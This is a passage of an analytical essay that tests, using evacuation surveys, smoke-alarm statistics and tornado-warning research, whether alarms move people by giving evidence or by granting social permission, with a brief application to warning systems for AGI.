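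*Smoke Alarms and the Human Response* (Ball and Dadswell, 2023) describes a survey in which 74% of people said they would ignore a fire alarm completely. If they could see flames and smoke, their top-ranked actions were to get the children and leave, or to leave immediately. This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's comparison. The survey covers only what people said they would do, and visible flames are a much plainer sign than the white vapour of 1968. But of 375 people who evacuated a 32-storey American office building during a real fire, 65% said they had carried on with what they were doing or waited for clear instructions before responding to the alarm.

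Grace makes the same point with two films. One is a rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm rings in the smoky room and people sitting beside actors stay in their seats. Grace notes that the device is probably a household smoke detector, not a building alarm. The film is some evidence against the permission view, since these people should have left if alarms reliably free people from the embarrassment of leaving. But the actors stayed seated too, which gave the subjects good reason to think that leaving was still embarrassing, even if the alarm would have removed the embarrassment in a group of real subjects. A better test would put only real subjects in the smoky room and sound an alarm for half of the groups.

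The other film has an alarm but no smoke. People wait for somebody to tell them what to do, and many become increasingly nervous. Quite a few assume that someone will come and lead them outside if it is important. When a person in a vest tells them to go, they respond very quickly.

One of the films also claims that ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths restaurant in Manchester because diners didn't want to leave without paying. Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports this. The evacuation expert Ed Galea describes it differently, saying that people who had already paid could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish their meals. On Galea's account, these diners stayed because they misjudged the danger rather than because they were reluctant to break a social rule, so permission to leave would not have corrected their mistake.

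Yudkowsky sets out to explain a fact that is less certain than it seems. Fire alarms clear schools but not airports, and a theory of how they work has to explain the difference.

### How strong the evidence is

Yudkowsky's experience of alarms without fires is a fair guide to how probable a fire is when an alarm sounds. But the strength of the alarm as evidence depends on how much it raises that probability, and so also on how probable a fire was before it sounded.

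Suppose, as an illustration, that one alarm in 50 is a real fire. NFPA's *Home Structure Fires* counts 363,000 reported home fires in the United States in 2018. With roughly 125 million households in the country, that is one fire per home every 340 years or so, which makes the chance that one starts in any particular hour about one in three million. Let us say one in a million, to allow for fires that nobody reports. A person with no other sign of fire who hears the alarm goes from odds of 1 to 999,999 to odds of 1 to 49, so the likelihood ratio is

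(1/49) ÷ (1/999,999) ≈ 20,400.

Very few things that happen in an ordinary day are such strong evidence of anything. The earlier example of the sleeper gave the siren a likelihood ratio of only 20. It also ended at about 2%, but that was because it started from odds of 1 to 1,000, which are far too high for an ordinary night.

The ratio depends on the assumptions. For a block of a hundred apartments, the starting probability of a fire might be one in 10,000, which lowers the ratio to about 200. If only one alarm in 500 is real, the ratio for the single home is about 2,000. Grace recalls reading, but is unsure where, that at least 15% of alarms that call the fire brigade automatically are real, which would put the ratio above 170,000. On all of these figures, the alarm is strong evidence of a fire for somebody who knew nothing before, but a fire is still improbable.

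A 2% chance of fire is enough to justify leaving. Suppose that going outside takes ten minutes, and that staying put in a real fire kills one person in 1,000 who would otherwise have lived. Both figures are invented, and the second is meant to be low. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 21 million minutes to lose. At a 2% chance of fire, staying costs her on average

0.02 × 0.001 × 21,000,000 = 420 minutes,

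or seven hours, against the ten minutes that she saves. On these figures she should leave whenever the chance of fire is above about one in 2,100. People who walk out for an alarm that is nearly always false may therefore be responding sensibly to the evidence, and their leaving doesn't show that something other than evidence moved them.

The same calculation can justify the airport porters in ignoring an alarm. If an alarm goes off once a day with no fire, the chance of hearing a false one in any given hour is about 1 in 24, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 24. The alarm then raises the chance of fire from one in a million to about one in 42,000, and people who stay lose half a minute on average, so it is rational to doubt the alarm and ignore it. The porters do respond to a radio call from somebody who has checked.

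The groups who stayed in the smoke are harder to excuse. If a 2% chance of fire justifies going outside, the smoke should have justified it too, provided that it made a fire at least as likely as an alarm does, and Yudkowsky thinks smoke is the better evidence. Rational doubt explains less of their behaviour than it seemed to. In the earlier calculation, two calm companions lowered a woman's estimate from 2% to 0.35%, even on the generous assumption that each had made up his own mind, and 0.35% is still seven times the level at which she should leave. Perhaps the subjects dismissed the idea of fire more firmly than the evidence allowed, as their talk of steam and air conditioning suggests, or trusted the university not to put them in danger. They may instead have stayed because they feared looking foolish, but then they must have either dreaded that as much as losing about an hour of life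 or not compared the two at all.

Yudkowsky's case is strongest for people who are already sitting in smoke. Once a person has seen smoke, the alarm may add little except that a machine has detected it too, which perhaps makes it a bit less likely to be steam. The alarm's likelihood ratio was 20,000 for somebody with no other sign of fire, but it may be close to 1 for her. If people in smoke nevertheless got up as soon as an alarm rang, new evidence could hardly be the reason. That behaviour would favour the permission view, or at least rule out the evidence view for these people. The closest anybody seems to have come to observing it is the filmed rerun, in which people stayed where they were.

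### What else an alarm might change

Grace goes through the ways an alarm might get people out of a building and thinks alarms work through a mixture of them. The table shows where each mechanism should have its largest effect.

| What the alarm supplies | Why people leave | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | They expect no one to judge them for leaving | Groups of people who already suspect a fire |
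| Impersonal evidence they can cite | They can point to the alarm instead of trusting their own nose | One worried person among sceptics |
| An order from an authority | Staying means trouble with the people in charge | Schools, dormitories and some workplaces |
| A norm | Leaving is what a cooperative person does | Places with a settled custom of leaving |
| A trigger for an earlier promise | They said beforehand that they would go | People who made a plan |
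| An unbearable noise | Staying hurts | Everyone in earshot, even those sure there is no fire |
| News of a fire | Their estimate of the danger jumps | Sleepers and people in another part of the building |

Yudkowsky himself proposes that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, and Grace asks what it makes common knowledge. It can hardly be that there is a fire, since there usually isn't one. It could be that an alarm is ringing. An alarm creates common knowledge better than smoke does, because whoever hears it knows that the others hear it too, while a person can notice a little smoke privately and others may think she has mistaken steam for it. But everyone must still judge how serious the alarm is, and someone who takes it more seriously than the others do can still look frightened.

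The alarm might instead create common knowledge of a small risk, say 1%. In theory, this could do more to make people leave than a larger risk that they know of only privately. A woman who puts the chance of fire at 5% may stay if she fears that her friends will think she is running from a 0.01% risk, but leave over a 1% risk that they all acknowledge. Grace doubts that this happens in practice, because hardly anyone knows what probability of fire an alarm implies. She also doubts that knowledge of smoke is so private, because people who have noticed the smoke can guess why someone is leaving, and those who missed it have no reason to think the person leaving is afraid.

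In the version of the permission view she finds most realistic, an alarm creates common knowledge that it is correct to leave. People may not know how likely a fire is or how much risk justifies walking out, and they would expose themselves to ridicule by deciding for themselves. With an alarm, they don't have to decide. If so, we would expect people to leave without complaint, but she expects a good deal of irritation and insistence that there is no fire. She adds that complaining could be a good way to leave without looking afraid. If the alarm in her own house went off and there was no smoke, she would feel silly standing in the street and would not expect many people to join her.

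Her general objection is that common knowledge is fragile. If alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, nobody who hears one can be certain that it has succeeded, or that the others think it has. This is a good argument against strict common knowledge, but the permission view needs only the weaker kind.

A more serious difficulty for the permission view is that people may not recognise the alarm. Many modern alarms use a standard signal of three beeps and a pause, which is supposed to mean "evacuate" everywhere. In Canadian Consulting Engineer, Proulx and Richardson cite research in which 94% of building occupants did not know the signal or what it meant. A sound that people don't recognise can't create common knowledge that it is time to leave. The signal was fairly new at the time, and older bells may have been more familiar. Ball and Dadswell say that nobody knows whether recognition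 has improved since.

Grace thinks that citable evidence explains more than common knowledge does. People often think her foolish when she smells smoke and gets up to look for a fire, but reasonable when she does the same after an alarm. She compares the alarm to a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, used by a hypochondriac whose friends have stopped believing him. In the rule for when a person reacts, citable evidence raises q, the share of onlookers who would approve. It is therefore a kind of permission, but it comes in degrees and can help one person in one room. It also depends on evidence, because onlookers accept the alarm as an excuse only if they think a detector detects smoke more reliably than her nose.

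Grace's remaining explanations for why people who are awake leave when an alarm sounds involve reasons unrelated to fear. If a frail mother insisted on being taken outside at the first whiff of smoke, her son could leave out of family duty, and nobody would wonder whether he was scared. A painful noise also gives people a reason to leave. Grace once had to flee an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she nearly stopped worrying about fire, but she still remembers the sound with horror. Someone who has said "I'm not too worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes off, I'll go" also has a reason to leave when it sounds, though Grace doubts that such promises get many people out of buildings.

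She thinks authority is a big part of why people leave when an alarm sounds. The places where she has seen people leave are mostly schools and dormitories, where anyone who stays will have to argue with the university police or the fire brigade. The authorities don't have to overcome any embarrassment, because the police are following a protocol that someone wrote calmly, long before any fire, without looking frightened.

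Proulx's drills help distinguish these mechanisms. The residents had read a memo announcing a drill, so the alarm can't have given most of them evidence that a fire was likely. They also had little need of permission, because they were in their own apartments, mostly out of sight of the neighbours, and could take part in a drill without looking frightened. Most of those who heard the alarm still left within minutes, as one would expect if they were obeying a rule or cooperating with the building and the fire department. The drills don't show that people leave for the same reasons when they think a fire might be real.

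Research on spoken warnings also fits the view that authority matters. Proulx and Richardson write that occupants take a voice message most seriously, whether it comes over loudspeakers or directly from staff, but that recorded messages have proved ineffective and sometimes dangerous. Everyone in a corridor hears a recording together, just as they would a live voice, so common knowledge can't explain the difference. A live speaker has probably looked at the situation, which makes her message better evidence, and she can also give an order.

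### The Cook County fire

A fire in Chicago shows how people respond when they hear a voice and no siren. At about 5 p.m. on Friday 17 October 2003, a storage room caught fire on the 12th floor of the Cook County Administration Building, a 36-storey office block. Six people died. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reports a survey of the people who worked there. Of the 551 who replied, 89 had been in the building during the fire.

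The building's fire alarm would sound only if staff switched it on, and nobody did. Four of the 89 heard a local alarm on their floor. The rest relied on smoke, colleagues and a loudspeaker. In the office where the fire began, one employee smelled smoke, mentioned it to her co-workers, went to look, found flames on a bookcase and told the others. They took a quick look, and one of them telephoned the building's emergency number. This is close to how Grace thinks groups usually deal with danger. The employees were not especially cautious, since three of them then locked files and money in a safe while the smoke came down to head height.

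Elsewhere in the building, 36 people first heard a message to evacuate the 12th floor. Eight of them started to leave at once although they were on other floors, citing signs of fire as well as the message. The other 28 talked it over with colleagues or got ready to go. A little later, everyone was told over the loudspeaker to leave. After hearing a second message, all but two of the people still there started to evacuate. Those two kept working because the message they had heard was about the 12th floor, which was not theirs. One left when he heard a third message for the whole building, and the other when his co-workers urged him to.

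Everyone who heard the message about the 12th floor could assume that others had heard it too and that nobody would think it odd to be concerned. If they had lacked only permission, this message would have given them what they needed. Yet most of them asked what it meant and whether it applied to them, which are questions about the danger and the instructions. But the message for the whole building changed several things at once, by implying a worse fire, telling everyone to leave, and making it seem normal to leave.

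The survey also asked people why they had left their floor, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for leaving | Share of the 78 who gave a reason |
|---|---|
| They saw or smelled signs of fire | 47% |
| They heard a loudspeaker message | 31% |
| Other people's behaviour or conversation | 27% |
| They were leaving for the day anyway | 24% |
| Concern for their own safety | 10% |

Evidence of fire was the reason people gave most often for leaving, and it was the main reason on the lower and middle floors, where smoke was common. On the top floors only three people mentioned it, and most left because of a message or because it was the end of the week. Few people cited concern about safety, but someone who wrote that she left because she smelled smoke was presumably concerned. The low figure therefore need not mean that people are reluctant to admit fear, as a defender of the permission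 view might say.

Being with others had mixed effects on evacuation. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were with others when they first noticed something, and the average delay before setting off was five minutes. Half waited for others before leaving, but 45% said they had left because they were told to, more often by a co-worker than by a supervisor or the loudspeaker. Ball and Dadswell describe a recent replication of the smoke experiment in which passive bystanders discouraged people from leaving and active ones encouraged it.

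Leaving was not always safe. The six who died were in a stairwell whose doors had locked behind them. Some of the people coming down met firefighters at the 12th floor, who sent them back up into thickening smoke. The building's fire plan called for evacuating only the eight floors around the fire and keeping everybody else where they were. Half of the respondents tried to use the lifts, against their training and the signs, and Proulx and Reid think this may have saved lives. A calculation that treats ten minutes as the only loss from going outside therefore won't hold for every building.

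### Sleepers and people alone

Home smoke alarms are the best evidence for Grace's view that alarms help mainly by alerting people who have seen little or no sign of fire. If alarms worked mainly by removing embarrassment, they should do little for people who are asleep or live alone, because those people aren't trying to look calm for anyone.

Smoke alarms appear to prevent many deaths in home fires. Working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to the latest NFPA figure, reported in Security Sales & Integration's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). An earlier NFPA report, *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, found that the risk was about half as great in homes with working alarms between 2012 and 2016. Ball and Dadswell cite a reduction of 55% for 2014 to 2018, and a meta-analysis of American and Australian studies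 in which working alarms halved the death rate but did not significantly reduce injuries. They also describe 17,000 mobile homes that the US government bought for disaster relief after Hurricane Agnes and fitted with an alarm outside the bedrooms. Over the following years, the homes had about as many fires as statisticians expected, and nobody died.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and homes with working alarms differ from homes without them. OCFA reports that about 43% of home fire deaths occur in properties without smoke alarms. Security Sales & Integration reports a survey in which 99% of American households said they had at least one. If both figures were right, a home without an alarm would have about 75 times the death rate of a home with one. A device that cuts deaths per fire by 60% can explain only a small part of that gap. The rest must come from other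 differences between the homes, or from a survey that misses the people most at risk. Differences between homes also affect the 60% figure to some degree, since people who maintain their alarms are probably careful in other ways.

The pattern of deaths gives some further support. Ball and Dadswell report that the fatality rate in fires is about three times higher during sleeping hours than waking hours. Among people who died in home fires, those without a working alarm were more likely to have been asleep, while those with one were more likely to have been close to where the fire started or to have tried to fight it. We would expect this if alarms were saving sleepers and doing less for people who already knew about the fire. Grace recalled data suggesting that most victims are awake and that the early afternoon is the deadliest time, but she could not find most of it again and gave it little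 weight. The North Carolina state fire marshal's *2025 Fatality Report* puts the highest risk in the early morning, which goes against the data she recalled but supports her theory.

Alarms also fail, as this theory predicts, when they don't wake people. In one study, parents set off the smoke alarm nearest their child's bed one to three hours after the child fell asleep, and 78% of the children, aged 5 to 15, slept through 30 seconds of it. Children, older people and people who have been drinking wake far more reliably to a lower and more complex tone than to the usual high-pitched beep, while unimpaired adults wake well to either. These differences depend on hearing and sleep, not on the opinions of onlookers.

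A defender of Yudkowsky can rightly object that his example is a public building full of people who are awake, and that death rates from home fires don't cover that case. The death rates do show that the best-measured benefit of fire alarms comes from alerting people to a fire they didn't know about. They don't show whether people who are awake and have seen the smoke also need permission to act.

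### Drills and fire codes

Defenders of the permission view have a better reply. A beep has no natural meaning, and people learned that it means "leave" because legislators required alarms, committees standardised the sound and schools held drills. Drills also create common knowledge, since everyone hears the signal, sees everyone else leave, and sees that nobody laughs. On this account, the permission view fits both the alarm's success in schools, where drills maintain the shared understanding, and its failure in airports, where daily false alarms have destroyed it.

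Grace concedes much of this. She observes that even the common knowledge explanation depends on people having already invented the fire alarm and somehow learned that it means going outside. She doubts that we would run outside so fast if alarms were natural objects that happened to be just as sensitive to fire.

But drills teach obedience as well as shared understanding, and their results don't show which of the two gets people out. Ball and Dadswell also find surprisingly little research on whether drills improve people's behaviour in real fires, because most of the work has collected data for engineers' evacuation models. Repeated drills may even make people take alarms less seriously. In the Cook County survey, one of the few sources on how drills affect behaviour in real fires, some 85% of the respondents had taken part in a drill, but only about 20% understood the building's evacuation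 plan. Proulx and Reid conclude that the respondents had mainly learned to expect somebody to give them instructions in a fire. Many of them did wait for instructions when the fire came, so the drills had shaped their behaviour, though not as the planners intended.

If drills mainly gave people permission, they should have little effect on people nobody is watching. But a 1961 sleep experiment suggests that instruction has an effect of its own. Researchers told people before they went to sleep to respond to one harmless sound, such as a doorbell, and not to others. In the deepest sleep, the response rate for the chosen sound rose from 25% to 90%. The sleepers had learned what the sound was for and acted on it without an audience. A fire drill probably has a similar effect on people who are awake, in addition to any effect on their fear of ridicule.

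*Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong*, a survey of 327 occupants, found that people who had been in a building fire might respond to an alarm sooner, while some of the others would take it for a false alarm or a test. A past fire makes the danger seem more likely to someone who lived through it, but does not give her permission from neighbours who did not. Proulx and Richardson advise building managers to explain the cause of every alarm, so that occupants trust the system more and respond better. This advice would make sense on either the evidence view or the permission view, since people who trust the system will also expect their neighbours to trust it.

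If fire alarms work because institutions built them, AGI may lack one because institutions haven't built it. Yudkowsky argues that no development in AI will be clear enough to settle the matter by itself, and Grace answers that smoke alone didn't settle it for fires either. She suggests building an alarm with a measure of risk, a threshold that people accept in advance, and a specific act of caution that specific people must take when the measure passes it. A company could also appoint something like a fire warden, with the authority to stop a project. Such an alarm could get people to act without first persuading each of them that the danger was real. Its weakness, as Grace points out, is that it could do this without being accurate. A dormitory alarm is no better a guide than anyone's own judgment to whether burnt toast warrants calling the fire brigade, and an authority that ordered researchers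 to stop work on AI might judge the risk no better than they did.

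## Tornado warnings and false alarms

The United States already runs something like the alarm that Grace suggests building for AI. Forecasters at the National Weather Service watch for tornadoes, issue a warning when the signs pass a threshold, and advise people what to do. They also count false alarms, so researchers can study whether people respond less in places where false alarms are more common.

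According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a local forecast office issues a warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. People hear the warning through outdoor sirens, television, radio, phone alerts or a special weather radio. The official advice is to shelter at once, which for most people means staying where they are. The evidence view and the permission view predict different responses to changes in the warning.

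| What changes | If warnings work as evidence | If warnings work as permission |
|---|---|---|
| More of the past warnings were false | Fewer people shelter, provided they know the record | Fewer people shelter only if neighbours now scoff at those who do |
| The same words come by siren instead of private radio | No difference | More people shelter, since everyone knows that everyone heard |
| Neighbours go indoors | More people shelter, if the neighbours may know something | More people shelter |
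| The forecast includes a probability | People respond according to the number | Little difference, unless others have seen the number too |

A drop in response after many false alarms is therefore weaker support for the evidence view than it seems. After a dozen false warnings, neighbors may be amused by a family that still runs to the basement, so false alarms can weaken people's sense of permission to shelter as well as the warnings' credibility. But many people hear a tornado warning at home, where only their own household can see what they do. The social penalty for sheltering there is probably smaller than for walking out of a meeting.

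### How often the warnings are wrong

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows in the warned area during the warned time. If an office issues 100 warnings in a year and tornadoes follow 29 of them, its ratio is 71%. The Weather Service's official ceiling is also 71%, according to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, a report for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The agency met its target in nine of the twelve years from 2011 to 2022. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* gives ratios of 73% for 2011 and 70% for 2015, so about seven warnings in ten are false.

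As with fire alarms, a high share of false warnings does not make a warning weak evidence. Bewley and colleagues count about 1,400 tornadoes in an average year, and the country has about 3,100 counties, so an average county has one every two years or so. The chance that one touches down there in any given hour is about 1 in 20,000. A warning that is false 71% of the time raises the chance to 29%, which gives it a likelihood ratio of

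(29/71) ÷ (1/19,999) ≈ 8,200.

On a stormy evening, when the chance might already be 2% an hour, the same warning has a likelihood ratio of only 20.

Forecasters can lower their false alarm ratio without forecasting any better, by waiting for clearer signs before they issue a warning. Bewley and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters did this after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. They issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes came without a warning, and people had less time to take cover.

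How much the ratio should matter to a household depends on numbers that no household knows. Suppose that a tornado somewhere in the warned area has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a particular house, and that staying out of shelter there kills one person in 200 who would otherwise have lived. Both figures are invented. By the same calculation as for fire alarms, ignoring a warning costs someone with 21 million minutes left to live, on average,

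0.29 × (1/500) × (1/200) × 21,000,000 ≈ 61 minutes.

If sheltering takes 20 minutes, a well-informed person should do it in any county with a false alarm ratio below about 90%. But if her house has only a 1 in 1,500 chance of being in the path, that threshold falls to about 71%. In the first case, she would shelter equally often in counties with ratios of 60% and 80%, but in the second she would shelter only in the county with the 60% ratio. The evidence view therefore doesn't always predict that people in counties with worse records will respond less, so finding no difference between counties would not refute it.

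### Whether false alarms keep people from sheltering

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, those that struck places with a higher false alarm ratio killed and injured more people. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between places, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on how they defined the local ratio. The natural explanation is that people who have heard many false warnings don't take shelter. However, Simmons and Sutter observed casualties, not behaviour, and places with poor warning records may differ from others in ways their model missed.

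Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Each interview took place within a month of the event. They sorted the answers into doing nothing, seeking information or protecting property, and sheltering, then compared them with each county's official false alarm ratio over about three years. Their coefficients imply that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds relative to doing nothing were about 39% lower for sheltering and about 24% lower for seeking information or protecting property.

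Trainor and colleagues call this the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but urge caution. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. More seriously, the false alarm ratio differed only between counties, so the result depends on 17 places rather than 804 independent people. Some of those places had a violent tornado, some had a weak one and two had none, but the model doesn't include the strength of the storm. If the counties with lower false alarm ratios also happened to have more frightening storms, the same pattern would appear even if false alarms had no effect.

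When interviewees rated how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50%. A county's actual ratio did not predict people's ratings once the model controlled for other factors. The actual ratio did predict what people did, but their ratings did not.

People's impressions differ from the official count for good reasons. Nobody tells the public that a warning was false. A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down ten miles from your house, even though it looks the same as a false alarm from your window. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of those interviewed described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

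It is harder to see how a record that people misjudge could change what they do. They may learn from experience without keeping a tally, as someone can come to distrust a colleague without being able to list his mistakes. That would fit the evidence view. Or a local custom of ignoring sirens may have developed, which people follow because their neighbours do. Newcomers would then respond less without knowing the record, either because they take their neighbours' calm as a sign of safety or because they don't want to look foolish. Trainor and colleagues did not ask about neighbours, so their interviews can't show which of these explanations is right.

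In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether people took protective action. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions did not correlate with the official figures. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter, and so were those who thought the alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms, trust the forecasters more and take more care. If so, the correlation doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter.

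Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker responses to hypothetical future warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) states in a briefing that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio have been less effective over time at triggering early action. But Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes and floods in which false alarms made little or no difference. The field studies make it likely that false alarms modestly weaken responses to tornado warnings, but they don't establish this, and none of them separates the effect of lost credibility from that of lost permission.

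### Warnings that state a probability

A laboratory experiment can test how people respond to false alarms without the influence of neighbours. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads overnight. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and that false alarms had a significant but moderate effect.

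Very high rates of false alarms made decisions worse, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Participants who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

Participants in this task had learned that the advice was often wrong. Nobody risked looking foolish in front of the neighbours, so a loss of permission is unlikely to explain why they ignored it. This is the clearest evidence in the weather research that a warning with a poor record loses force because it is weaker evidence. However, the stakes were small, and participants made many similar decisions with prompt feedback, while a household may go years without learning how reliable a siren is.

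*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players decide whether to take a costly precaution. Forecasts that gave probabilities persuaded more players to take it than flat recommendations did, because flat recommendations conveyed false certainty and so were more prone to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefits of both. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports that inaccurate snow forecasts reduced people's trust, but less so when the forecast included a probability.

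Giving a probability does not always protect a forecaster's reputation. *Weathering Climate Change* reports an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic forecasts. Those who experienced a false alarm lowered their opinion of the forecasts, did worse in later rounds and offered less money for a real forecasting service. A dry day does not make a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong, since three in ten such days should be dry. The farmers were right to trust the forecasts somewhat less after a dry day, but their worse results afterwards suggest that they lowered their trust too far.

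These experiments show that people use the information in a warning when no audience is present, but not that a probability would work as well during a real warning, with other people around. An instruction to shelter spares people from deciding whether a 29% chance justifies getting into the bath under a mattress. If one family member thinks it does and another laughs at the idea, they may have an argument that the instruction would have settled. Grace considered the same possibility for fire alarms.

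### What people look for before they act

People rarely take shelter as soon as they hear a warning. They first look outside, turn on the television, telephone a relative or ask whoever is nearby, which researchers call "milling". In their 1990 review of research on public warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen wrote that a person has to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to her and then choose what to do. She may look for confirmation at every stage. The residents were milling when they checked their corridors after an apartment alarm rang, as were the office workers in Chicago who asked one another whether a message applied to their floor.

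Warning researchers took the term "milling" from the study of crowds. In the "emergent norm" theory of the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, people in an unfamiliar situation mill about until they have worked out both what is happening and what it would be proper to do. The evidence view covers the first of these and the permission view the second, so the fact that people mill doesn't favour either view.

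What people check after a tornado warning can help show whether they want evidence or permission. Someone who checks a radar map alone on her phone is looking for information about the storm. The map can show whether the storm is heading towards her, but not whether the neighbours would approve of her going to the basement. She might want the map to convince a sceptical husband, as citable evidence of the kind Grace describes, but then she would have to show it to him. Looking at the sky is also a search for information. Checking whether the neighbours' cars are still in their drives fits both views, since their behaviour is a clue to the danger and to what they would think of her. A call to her sister could serve either purpose, depending on whether she asks what her sister has heard or what her sister is going to do.

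Residents' responses to the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, give some evidence about what ends the search. The Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made residents complacent, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The agency's assessment also found that most of the residents it interviewed did not shelter at the first warning but waited for something out of the ordinary, such as the sight of the storm, an urgent broadcaster or a second round of sirens.

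The first sirens were as public as the second. Anyone who heard them could assume that their neighbours had too, so people waiting only for common knowledge of a warning already had it. From the second sounding, people also learned that this was not a routine alert. A defender of the permission view can answer that routine sirens no longer made it acceptable to hide, and that only an unusual one could make it acceptable again. That is possible, but it makes permission depend on how much people learn about the danger from the siren, and no such explanation is needed for the effect of seeing the storm.

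In the telephone interviews, Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties where warnings had a worse record were more likely to do nothing at all. If people sought information to make up for unreliable warnings, they should have sought more of it in those counties. The finding makes sense if checking takes time or effort. Checking is then worthwhile only for people who are unsure, since those nearly sure of the danger will shelter anyway and those nearly sure there is none will ignore the warning. A poor record could lead some people who would have checked to ignore the warning instead. But the researchers counted seeking information together with protecting property, such as moving a car under cover, so the result may partly reflect how many people protected property.

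People also gather evidence by waiting, and this can mislead them. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead of a tornado reduced casualties, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One suggested reason is that people conclude the warning was false when no tornado comes soon. Suppose that half of the tornadoes that follow a warning arrive within ten minutes, and half of the remainder in the ten minutes after that. A person who starts with a 29% expectation of a tornado should lower it to about 17% after ten quiet minutes and 9% after twenty. Her growing doubt is reasonable, even if she leaves the basement just before the tornado arrives. This explanation doesn't require her to fear ridicule, but the pattern is only a correlation and could have other causes.

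### What casualty figures and surveys can't settle

The weather research supports the objection that real warnings carry information. Most tornado warnings prove false, but a warning is still strong evidence for someone who did not know that a storm was coming. In the salting experiment, people followed advice less when it had often misled them. Yudkowsky can accept all of this because his claim concerns people who already suspect the danger and can see one another, a situation most tornado research does not examine.

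Casualty figures are especially indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings, because they do not show whether a victim heard the warning, looked for confirmation, or reached a shelter that then collapsed. Deaths also come from very few tornadoes. In its response to Bewley and colleagues, the Weather Service's parent agency wrote that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of those kill one person. At 1,400 tornadoes a year, that is about 20 deadly ones, so a few unusual storms can change the totals a good deal.

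Surveys measure behaviour more directly, but they reach only survivors who are willing to talk, and they rely on people knowing their own motives. The students in the smoke-filled room insisted that their companions had not influenced them. Similarly, a woman who didn't take shelter during a warning because her husband didn't may sincerely say that she thought it was a false alarm.

Better data would not be hard to collect. Researchers could compare people who received the same warning by siren and by private weather radio, ideally assigning the radios at random because people who buy them are probably more cautious to begin with. They could also tell some recipients of a phone alert how many of their neighbours had already taken shelter, though this would still mix evidence with permission, since the neighbours might know something about the danger.

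The Weather Service lacks even the simpler figures. Bewley and colleagues found that it held no data on how the public responds to its messages, and that a survey it was planning would not provide any. Its parent agency accepted their recommendation to assess how the Weather Service's communication affects what people do. In December 2025 their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, again listed the lack of such an assessment among its findings.

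## Laboratory games on common knowledge

Tornado researchers have not compared a siren that everyone hears with a private message that has the same content. Psychologists can make this kind of comparison in a laboratory game, where they control who hears what and who knows that the others have heard it. They have found that people often hold back from a joint effort until the news is public. But when one person's help is enough for everybody, public news can make each person less willing to help.

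### Two people who need each other

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, studied people who could earn more together than alone. One of the colleagues was the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* counts four experiments and 1,033 people. Participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs, which he did only when the price was high enough. Invented profits show the baker's problem:

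| | The butcher makes hot dogs | The butcher makes something else |
|---|---|---|
| The baker makes hot dog buns | 9 | 0 |
| The baker makes dinner rolls | 6 | 6 |

If r is the probability that the butcher makes hot dogs, buns earn 9 × r on average and rolls earn 6, so the baker should make buns only if r is above two thirds. Even if the baker knows that the price is high, the butcher must know it too, and must expect the baker to know it, and so on.

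Every baker learned the price, and the researchers varied what the baker and the butcher knew about each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives the results:

| How the news arrived | Bakers who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge: a messenger told only the baker | About 10% |
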